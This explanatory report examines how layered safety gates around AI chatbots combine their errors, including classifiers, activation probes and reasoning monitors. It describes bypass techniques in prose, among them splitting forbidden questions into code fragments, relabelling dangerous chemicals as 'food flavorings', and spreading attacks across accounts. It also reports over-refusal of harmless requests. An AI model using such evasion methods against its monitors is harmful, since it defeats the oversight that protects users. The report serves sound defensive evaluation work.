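Young suggests that some developers may have trained their guards on the public prompts, though the results can't prove it. The new prompts differed from the public ones in subject as well as wording. All guards combined missed 87% of the harmful prompts with a corporate framing and 74% of those with a research framing, compared with 8% to 24% across the categories of one standard benchmark. Young wrote only 28 corporate prompts and 47 research prompts, expecting them to be hard to detect.

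The smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had higher overall accuracy than the larger ones. Two guards answered the prompt instead of labelling it in 11% and 14% of their responses. An operator can limit the damage by treating any output that isn't a valid label as a flag, and by never showing the guard's text to the user.

### GOV.UK Chat's pilots

In its two public pilots, GOV.UK Chat received about 26,500 questions from nearly 10,800 people. The Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts to jailbreak it and reports that the guardrails stopped all of them.

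If future attempts resemble those 508, the true success rate is probably below 0.6%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. But most members of the public who test a government chatbot are unlikely to be as skilled or persistent as a specialist. The team also could not count an attempt that fooled both the guardrails and the people who reviewed the conversations.

According to DSIT, the AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the resistance of the government's chatbot to jailbreaks, as did a separate IT security assessment. Both found it resilient overall but warned that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail. In November 2024, DSIT had acknowledged that no language model is immune and that the team had run into the problem in its own tests.

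### How Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company had to repair a gate within weeks of launching the model. Researchers at Amazon got past the cybersecurity gate, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls were imposed on 12 June, three days after the models' release. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

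The company then trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

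The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence about the next one. The repair also increased false alarms in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not published by how much. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from flagging more requests overall, as a lower threshold would.

Anthropic sets a low threshold to defend against rewording. Suppose a harmful request has a risk score of 0.6 and a clever rewording lowers it to 0.2. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would pass the reworded request, but one with a threshold of 0.1 would still flag it. The low threshold also blocks many harmless requests, which form the "safety margin" that the company used for biology too. A small bypass then unlocks only requests in this margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic considers the Amazon finding a bypass of this kind, because every other model it tested, including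 the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

When the suspension began, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it suspected no provider could yet achieve perfect resistance to bypasses. It aimed to make each bypass either narrow or very hard to find, and to detect successful ones quickly. It argued that a narrow bypass should not force the recall of a widely used model.

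Anthropic later published a draft scale for grading bypasses, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The grade depends on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest grade whatever its other features. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would presumably get that grade. The principle is reasonable, but the company has an obvious interest in a scale that would have classed the finding behind its suspension as minor.

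### Giving the gate more context

A gate that judges the query and the reply together is harder to bypass with coded language, because each helps to explain the other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this design allowed fewer than half as many serious bypasses per attempt as separate input and output classifiers, but used about 50% more compute. Judging the two together can also cause errors. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, shows that a harmful prompt makes guards more likely to flag even a safe reply. At the charity, such a guard could block a kind and careful answer to a dangerous question and send a template instead.

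Reading the whole conversation helps with requests that unfold over several messages. But if the gate rereads everything at each turn, it must process 210 turns of text instead of 20 for a conversation of 20 equally long turns, unless the software can reuse earlier calculations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reduces this processing by converting each turn into a compact numerical summary. A small model looks for patterns across the summaries and returns to the detailed text only when necessary. On 14,038 conversations, its F1 was 94%, seven points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative tested, and its false-alarm rate was half as high. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company.

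High scores on artificial conversations can be misleading here too. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares guards by the probability that a risky conversation gets a higher score than a harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3 reached almost 100% on artificial conversations but only 69.5% on human-written ones. On the human-written conversations, Qwen3Guard still reached 99.7%, and the paper's own small network, trained only on artificial conversations, reached 91.9%.

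### Watching accounts over time

A user can also spread a task over several conversations. One simple defence checks each user's most recent queries, but after enough harmless queries, the suspicious ones are no longer among those checked. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* proposes keeping each user's most suspicious queries, up to 30 in its tests, however long ago the user sent them. This worked better than checking the most recent queries when harmless queries greatly outnumbered harmful ones.

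Somebody with several accounts can evade that check. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that looks across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and uses embeddings to group it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. In simulated traffic, this caught distributed cyberattacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that checked one conversation at a time. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which matters for the largest services. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

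All these methods require the operator to keep conversations and link them to users. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5, and conceded in its June statement that this "carries real costs for us with customers". GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for 12 months, according to DSIT. For the eating disorders charity, the drawbacks could outweigh the benefits, since people may confide in a chatbot only because they are anonymous.

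### Retraining on failures

However much context a gate has, some wording will eventually get past it, and the operator then has to repair it. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that does most of this work automatically for a guard model from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company:

1. Staff confirm a new type of failure and supply at least 30 examples.
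2. Language models use these to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless.
3. Software checks the labels and finds the examples that the current guard gets wrong. If the guard mostly misses this kind of threat, the training gives more weight to the misses, and if it mostly raises false alarms, to those.
4. The software retrains the guard, tests it, and either releases it or tries another correction.

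Each repair took 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system got the guard to meet the company's own standard for release on 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

Many of the harmless examples share the disguise or subject of the harmful ones, as in the training data for the HaloGuard models. For instance, a request for help quitting gambling might accompany a request for help promoting it.

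Even a fast repair comes after the failure. The system can look for unfamiliar subjects in live traffic, but it alerts staff only after it finds a group of at least 30 similar conversations. A charity with few users might never reach that number, and it could not accept 30 serious failures before acting.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) simulates the full cycle from alarm to repair for Llama Guard 3, using ten types of harm new to the traffic. A typical cycle required 600 labels, and some required 1,500. On test data not used in the repair, recall improved in only 44 of 79 cases.

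### Visible and hidden gates

A visible gate is easier to probe, so an operator could instead hide it, as Anthropic at first did with its gate for AI research. But a hidden gate is harder to trust, and the company soon told users, in a statement Willison quotes, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

GOV.UK Chat publishes its code but keeps its prompts private. This compromise makes an attack harder to plan while still letting users know that the checks exist.

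Probing a visible gate also leaves evidence, because the operator can see from each flag what somebody tried. Brown and colleagues had people attack their monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as distributed attacks, because the attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. An operator that keeps such records can be more open about its gate, but only if its users accept the record-keeping.

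## How errors combine across stages

A gated chatbot usually has several stages of checks. An input gate may flag a message, the language model may decline to answer it, and an output check may block the answer. Users see only the combined result. To predict that result from each stage's error rates, an operator needs to know how the stages connect and which messages reach each one.

### Two ways to connect classifiers

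An operator with two classifiers can let either one block a message, or block it only if both flag it. The arithmetic is simple if the classifiers err independently, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other on the same message neither more nor less likely. Let r₁ and r₂ be their recalls and a₁ and a₂ their false-alarm rates. If either may block, a risky message gets through only when both miss it, and a harmless one only when both pass it:

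joint miss rate = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

If both must agree, the rates multiply directly:

recall = r₁ × r₂

false-alarm rate = a₁ × a₂

The table applies these formulas to the eating disorders charity's 1,000 messages, 50 of which are risky. Classifier A has 95% recall and a 4% false-alarm rate, and classifier B has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate.

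| Arrangement | Recall | Risky messages missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95% | 2.5 | 38 |
| B alone | 90% | 5 | 19 |
| Either may block | 99.5% | 0.25 | 56 |
| Both must agree | 85.5% | 7.25 | 0.8 |

When both classifiers must agree to block a message, the pair misses more of the risky messages than either would alone, so adding a second classifier does not always make a system safer. With these numbers, letting either one block is better if a miss does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm.

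The same multiplication works for any number of stages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates it with invented rates for prompts that try to override a model's instructions. The model refuses 60% of them, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get past all three. But a stage helps only if the problem appears in the text it reads. In a second example, the malicious instruction is in a document that the software retrieves. The input classifier reads only the user's message and catches 5% of these attacks. The other two stages also do worse, and 42% get through.

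Each added stage also fails some harmless users. If two gates each flag 1% of harmless messages and the language model wrongly refuses 2%, the share that gets a proper answer is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 96%, even though no single stage fails more than 2%. The model's refusals are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the gates' logs.

If failures are independent, a 4% failure rate gives a one-in-three chance of at least one failure in a conversation of ten harmless messages. But failures would probably cluster. A nursing student asking about starvation all evening might run into several, while someone asking about the charity's opening hours would run into none.

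### Which risky queries reach the model

Multiplying the error rates of a gate and the language model behind it can underestimate the number of harmful answers, because the queries the gate misses are not a random sample. The gate catches the plainly worded requests and passes the well-disguised ones, and a disguise that works on the gate may also work on the model. For example, a gate with 95% recall passes 50 of 1,000 risky queries. If the model answers 10% of all risky queries harmfully but 40% of those the gate passes, it gives 20 harmful answers, while multiplying the error rates would give five.

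The 10% figure can still be correct. If the model answered all 1,000 queries, it would give 100 harmful answers, 20 to queries that the gate passes and 80 to the 950 that it blocks. The test that produced the 10% consisted almost entirely of queries that the model will never receive in use. The figure alone is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 50 harmful answers to the 50 queries that the gate passes.

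This selection effect is the reason to use a formula that holds whether or not the stages err independently:

end-to-end failure rate = P(gate misses) × P(model fails, given that the gate missed)

To measure the second factor, testers have to run risky queries through the gate and test the model on those that pass. If the gate stops 95% of risky queries, testers need about 10,000 of them to collect 500 that pass.

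The effect also makes a later stage look worse whenever an earlier one improves. Suppose a better gate passes only 20 of the 1,000 queries, the hardest ones, and the model fails on 12 of them. The model's failure rate on the queries it receives rises from 40% to 60%, but users get 12 harmful answers instead of 20.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which a monitor checks the model's replies. People on Gray Swan, a platform for testing AI systems with attacks, tried 28,367 times to get information about biological weapons from GPT-5. They submitted 277 high-quality reports of jailbreaks, which fell into six types. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each type, found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and judged that the other two were not real successes.

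These were the right cases to use, because the monitor matters only when the model has failed. But 60 examples of six techniques tell us little about how the monitor would handle a different technique. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to details of the monitor's design, found several jailbreaks that worked on the model but that the monitor flagged. It also found one that got past every layer, and OpenAI was still fixing that one when it published the card.

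### A cheap screen before an expensive check

Requiring two classifiers to agree lowers recall, but it can save a great deal of computation if the first one uses little. In such a cascade, a light classifier screens all traffic and passes only what it flags to a stronger one. A false alarm at the first stage triggers one extra check and does not block the user, so the operator can set a very low threshold there. If this raises the first stage's recall from 0.95 to 0.99, and the second stage has a recall of 0.90, the cascade's recall rises from 0.855 to 0.891.

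*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the Anthropic paper on judging the prompt and reply together, describes two cascades of this kind. Both guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage once and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In the earlier cascade, the first stage was a language model that used about one-third as much compute as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Improving the second stage could therefore save little more, so the researchers looked for a first stage that used less compute.

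They replaced it with a linear probe. While the main model processes text, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The main model has already done most of the computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

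A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm in a long reply. The researchers reduced this problem by averaging the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so a single odd token could not mark a whole reply as harmful. In use, the software keeps a running average of the scores.

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score combines both stages, each expressed as log-odds:

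final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The second stage therefore cannot always overrule the first. Suppose the software refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75 and the software refuses, even though the classifier alone would have allowed the exchange. If the probe gives 1 instead, the result is −0.35 and the exchange continues. The probe can also cause a miss on its own, because the classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates.

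The researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that the software records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Nearly all of the probe's flags therefore would not have led to a refusal.

The table compares four systems the researchers tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

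| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the most convincing result. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier in the second row and about one-thirtieth as much as the separate classifiers in the first. Part of this saving comes not from cascading but from a newer, more efficient classifier, which cut compute threefold by itself. The final cascade had a slightly higher refusal rate than the earlier one, but it was still well below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers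 in 2025.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, about 0.005 per thousand. However, that rate comes from a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, higher than the rate measured for any other system. The comparison is also uneven because the systems guarded different models, and the researchers changed the rewards and half the forbidden questions between campaigns.

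Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single method that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. They had not found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a universal jailbreak may exist even when paid attackers fail to find it.

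An attacker can defeat the system in the first row, where either stage may block, by disguising both the prompt and the reply. Some attackers split a forbidden question into pieces, hid them in a long block of code and told the model to reassemble them. They also had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The prompt classifier received harmless-looking fragments, and the reply classifier received text about flavorings.

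Getting past both stages made the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, both of which split up the prompt and disguised the output. On a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. A count of successful bypasses can therefore overstate the harm, because some of the answers are poor. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a skilled attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

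### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI also uses cascades to guard against biological weapons. In its GPT-5 monitor, a fast classifier first checks whether the content is about biology, not whether it is dangerous. If the content is about biology, a reasoning model decides which category of biological threat the reply falls into, if any, from a list, and whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, results from outside tools and the model's final answers.

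| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The system blocks a dangerous reply only if both stages flag it, so multiplying their recalls gives a combined recall of about 80%. This figure is only an illustration, because the two tests used different material. A detailed request about a pathogen is probably easier to recognise as biology than the average biology conversation. OpenAI also chose hard cases to test the reasoning monitor, including some that an earlier version had missed, so its recall on ordinary dangerous requests may be higher than 83.8%.

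A topic classifier has to escalate even biology homework questions, so the second stage receives more requests than it would behind a good danger detector. But the topic classifier is less sensitive to the wording of a request. Someone who presents weapons work as vaccine research is still writing about biology, so the request goes to the second stage. To avoid escalation, an attacker has to hide the subject itself, as in the text about food flavourings.

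OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later version that also covers cybersecurity. It has several topic classifiers, some of which read the main model's activations. If any of them flags content, a reasoning model makes the final decision. The system therefore catches dangerous content only if at least one topic classifier and the reasoning model both flag it. If two topic classifiers each had 90% recall and erred independently, at least one would flag 99% of dangerous content. If the reasoning model then caught 90% of that content, the whole system would have 89% recall, compared with 81% with only one topic classifier.

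For some higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers also pause the answer on the user's screen while a separate check runs. If the check finds no harm, the text resumes, so a first-stage false alarm causes a short wait for the user.

An operator can test both tiers together instead of multiplying their separate figures. Pignati (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Security*, quotes OpenAI's results from such a test of the monitor for GPT-5.6, an earlier model. The monitor's recall was 94.8% for biology but only 81.6% for cybersecurity. Pignati works for NeuralTrust, which sells its own safeguards for AI systems.

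Even these results leave out the language model's own refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards in place. The whole system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The newer system was therefore more cautious, but these figures alone are not enough to tell whether it was also better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

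In OpenAI's own tests, the Astra model without the monitors responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones. Adding monitors should not reduce refusals, so SecureBio's lower figure is probably due to different prompts and a different definition of success. SecureBio counted refusals, including replies that did not substantively answer the request, while OpenAI also counted answers too general to be dangerous as safe.

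### Errors that pass from one stage to the next

Besides missing a risky message, a stage can catch it but pass the wrong label to the next stage. If someone writes to the charity's chatbot, "I've stopped eating and I don't see the point of being here," the gate might label it a request for diet advice. The software would then send four sentences about regular meals instead of a crisis line. The message still counts as caught when recall is measured, because the gate flagged it.

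Suppose a gate flags 95% of risky messages and labels 90% of those correctly. It then sends the right template for only 85.5% of risky messages and the wrong one for 9.5%, and the remaining 5% go to the language model. Some users in the last group may be better off than those who get the wrong template, since a good model might recognise their distress. An operator should therefore measure how many risky messages get the correct reply, not just how many are flagged.

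A correct template can still disrupt the rest of the conversation. Suppose the gate blocks a request for a starvation diet and the user gets a template with a helpline number. What happens next depends on what the software keeps in the history that the language model receives:

- If it leaves out the template and the user writes, "I rang them and nobody answered," the model has no way of knowing whom the user rang.
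- If it keeps the blocked request and the user writes, "Go on, please," a gate that reads only the latest message will pass it, and the model may answer the original request.
- If it removes both, the model may treat a later question about calories as routine, because nothing in its input shows that the user has just asked how to starve.

Keeping both and giving the gate the full history avoids the worst of these problems, but the old request may then cause false alarms on new questions, as it can with Claude Fable 5. A test of single messages would not detect any of these failures.

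In some systems, one error can affect more than one conversation. OpenAI applies a stricter version of Astra's rules to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and under these rules the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. If an assessment is mistaken, the model can wrongly refuse many requests from that account even when it applies the stricter rules correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is coarse and may affect some valuable defensive work.

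In chatbots that retrieve documents, an error can pass through a later check because the check relies on the same faulty input. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of someone asking an insurance assistant about damage from a burst water heater. The policy excludes such damage, but the search misses that clause, and the model replies that the damage is covered. A check that compares the answer with the retrieved passages will find no contradiction.

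To find out which stage caused a wrong answer, Darapaneni and colleagues suggest first checking whether the retrieved passages contained the information needed. If they did not, the search failed, even if the answer matches the passages. If they did and the answer contradicts them, the model failed. This rule identified the right cause for 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes. Finding the cause matters because retraining the model would not fix a search that misses the relevant clause.

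Faults in the software that connects the stages can defeat all of them. While developing and attacking their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier can't screen traffic that a configuration error keeps from reaching it, and testing the classifier by itself would not expose the error.

Errors can also combine when people relax one stage because they trust another. Suppose a gate catches 95% of risky queries, the language model answers 10% of the rest harmfully, and an output check catches 90% of those answers. If the stages err independently, 0.5 harmful answers reach users per 1,000 risky queries. The gate's team, tired of false alarms, lets the gate's recall fall to 80%. It expects two harmful answers to reach users because it assumes the output check still catches 90%. Another team lets the output check's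 recall fall to 80% for the same reason, and expects one because it assumes the gate still catches 95%. With both changes, four harmful answers reach users, which is eight times the original number.

This mistake is easy to make with the threshold rule, because the rule allows a higher threshold when the language model safely declines most risky messages. The operator has to measure how often the model declines the additional messages that the higher threshold would let through, and repeat the measurement whenever another stage changes.

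A new language model is such a change even if the gates stay the same, because an output check must then judge replies with a different style and different mistakes. For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the monitors from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, and republished their old accuracy figures without rerunning the tests. The attacks on GPT-5 gave some evidence that the monitors still worked, but could not measure how many of the new model's harmless replies the monitors would block.

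## Whether stages fail on the same cases

Multiplying two stages' miss rates gives their joint miss rate only if the stages err independently. Stages that tend to miss the same messages have a higher joint miss rate, which includes a correlation term:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the stages' miss rates on the same set of risky messages, and p₁p₂ is the rate at which both would miss if their misses were independent. The correlation r is zero in that case, positive if the stages tend to miss the same messages and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The square root reflects how much each stage's results vary from message to message, and multiplying r by it gives the change in the joint miss rate.

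The eating disorders charity's classifiers A and B miss 5% and 10% of risky messages, so the square root is 0.065. The table shows what different correlations would mean for 1,000 risky messages.

| Correlation r | Joint misses | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 25% |
| 0.69 | 50 | 0% |

Even a modest correlation can greatly increase the number of joint misses, because p₁p₂ is so small. At r = 0.3, there are five times as many as under independence. The correlation in this example cannot exceed 0.69, which it reaches when B misses all 50 of the messages that A misses. B then adds nothing to A, although it catches 90% of risky messages when it runs alone.

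### Rules and language-model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured these correlations for gates that check each action of an AI agent before it happens. An agent is a language model that acts through other software, for example by running a command. Yang used 1,119 example actions, 560 of them labeled "block". Four chat models (three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) and a rule layer of 174 regular expressions each judged every action. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates.

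| | Two judges | Rules and one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Separate miss rates | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Measured joint miss rate | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Correlation r | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Equivalent independent layers | 1.32 | 2.06 |

The number of actions that both judges missed was nearly five times what would be expected if their errors were independent. The number that both the rules and the judge missed was close to what would be expected under independence.

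The last row translates each joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. Let g be the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two stages is √(p₁p₂). If n independent layers each missed a share g of the actions, they would jointly miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the measured joint miss rate, P_joint, and solving for n gives

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

For the two judges, g is 0.105, so n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32. For the rules and one judge, g = √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, so n = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06. A result just above 2 means that the rules and the judge both missed slightly fewer cases than independence predicts. With only seven joint misses, the difference is probably chance.

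This measure can be misleadingly high when one gate is much worse than the other. Suppose one gate misses 50% of risky messages, another misses 1%, and the worse gate misses everything the better one misses. The worse gate then adds nothing, but n is still ln(0.01) / ln(0.071), or 1.74. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value of n beside each result. That minimum was 1.00 for the two judges in the table and 1.06 for the rules and one judge, so neither result is an artefact of unequal miss rates.

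The other combinations gave similar results. The six pairs of judges were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, and the four pairs that combined rules with a judge were worth between 1.80 and 2.13. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. When Yang paired the OpenAI judge with one from DeepSeek on part of the data, the pair was worth 1.38 layers.

Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent. With seven joint misses in 560 cases, the true joint miss rate could be between 0.5% and 2.6%, and the upper figure is nearly twice what independence predicts. Yang also formally tested whether any remaining association was small enough to ignore, and none of the four pairs passed.

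The results also depend on what counts as a miss. The gates could return "review", which refers the action to a person, and the OpenAI judge did this for 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not, and the choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The same question arises for any chatbot that sends uncertain messages to staff. If no staff are on duty at night, a referral made then should probably count as a miss.

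### Why a better gate may not improve the stack

Operators usually choose a gate by its accuracy when it runs alone. In Yang's data, that accuracy was a poor guide to what the gate added to others. Extra rules about cloud computing reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But they prevented no joint misses when Yang combined the rule layer with any three of the judges. Nearly all the actions the extra rules newly caught came from one collection, and all four judges had already caught those.

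By the same count, the original rules caught 17 to 28 of the actions that three judges had all let through, depending on which three. A fourth judge caught 0 to 13 of those actions. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions when it ran alone, but it still caught two or three that each group of judges had missed.

The charity could waste effort in the same way by adding well-known diet terms to a keyword list. The list's recall would rise, but a guard model behind it would probably have caught the extra messages anyway.

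These results may not carry over to chatbots, because a dangerous command often has a recognisable form, while people can ask for a starvation diet in many ways. Reddy and Reddy's keyword filter missed nearly half of the risky prompts about dieting. Yang's rules also did badly on unfamiliar material. Yang, who developed the rule software, had adjusted the rules to two of the three collections of actions. The rules missed about 6% on those two, but 53% on the third, which included cloud computing and databases. Even if two gates fail independently, one that misses half of the risky messages still lets through about half of what the other misses.

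Yang also tried the gates on 558 risky code snippets from another research team. Every gate missed most of them. When rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, but they still overlapped less than the misses of paired judges.

### Seven safeguards around one model

A stack of chatbot safeguards is the subject of another 2026 paper. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

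- **Same behaviour.** Testers attack each safeguard separately and record which harmful requests succeed in some wording, which may differ between safeguards.
- **Same input.** Every safeguard judges exactly the same prompts. The correlation formula is about this quantity.
- **Assembled stack.** Testers attack the whole system at once, as a real attacker would.

Two gates can fail on the same behaviour without failing on the same input. Testers who attack each gate separately might get a request for a starvation diet past both, even though each gate would catch the wording that fools the other.

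Alotaibi and Ahmed added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The safeguards included a guard model, a filter for improbable text, two probes that read the model's activations, and an instruction that encourages refusals. The researchers used an automated attack to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests, and repeated the attack three times.

For the same behaviour, correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs without the guard model. The researchers also ran the attack repeatedly with no safeguard, and the results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. The highest pair was only 0.026 above this baseline, which itself varied by 0.094 between runs, so no pair stood out. The safeguards are not independent, since their correlations are well above zero, but the same overlap appears without any safeguard.

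Two safeguards' failures can also be highly correlated because neither safeguard has much effect. The researchers gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts, and two of them had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither had blocked a single prompt, so both "failed" whenever the unprotected model did. Four of the seven left the model's answer unchanged for at least 770 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. Anyone who measures these correlations should therefore also test the model without safeguards, to see which safeguards have any effect.

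Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the assembled stack's measured results with predictions from tests of each safeguard alone. They predicted that a harmful request would succeed only if it had succeeded against every safeguard separately, and that the stack would refuse a harmless prompt if any safeguard had refused it.

| | Predicted from the parts | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded, all seven safeguards | 2% | 2% |
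| Harmful requests that succeeded, without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
| Harmless prompts refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |
| Harmless prompts refused, without the guard model | 56% | 82% |

The guard model alone let 3% of the harmful requests succeed, so the other six safeguards added little measurable protection. All seven together refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with 26 for the guard model alone and 8 for the unprotected model.

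The safeguards tended to refuse the same harmless prompts, and the prediction of 60% already accounts for this overlap. If their refusals had been independent, the total would have been 81%. Overlap is an advantage here because gates that raise the same false alarms disturb fewer users. But the assembled stack lost that advantage by refusing 23 prompts that no safeguard refused alone. Some safeguards change the model's instructions or input, and together they can cause refusals that none of them causes separately.

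The thresholds also caused false alarms. The researchers set each adjustable safeguard to flag about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. At that threshold, one of the probes flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in the main test, which the benchmark's developers wrote as counterparts to the harmful ones. A threshold that suits a general assistant could be far too strict for the eating disorders charity, where most harmless messages are close to a risky subject.

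Vicuna-7B is much older and smaller than the models behind most chatbots in 2026, so the percentages themselves are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers repeated the work with Llama 2, another 2023 model of the same size, which refuses more readily. Few attacks succeeded against it, and the baseline correlation varied so much between runs, from 0.17 to 0.50, that the researchers could not compare the pairs.

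The results also depend on the kind of attack, so a correlation measured against one kind may not hold for another. A different kind of attack raised the share of harmful requests that got past the guard model from 3% to 19%, although it tried only about one-thirtieth as many prompts.

### Cases that are hard for every detector

Gates that share no flaws could still miss the same messages, because some messages may be hard for any detector to classify.

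The best-known evidence comes from software engineering. Engineers had proposed running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote, on the assumption that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this assumption on 27 programs that students at two American universities had written separately to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

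The programs were very reliable. In one million tests, six of them never failed, and the programs averaged about 700 failures each. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

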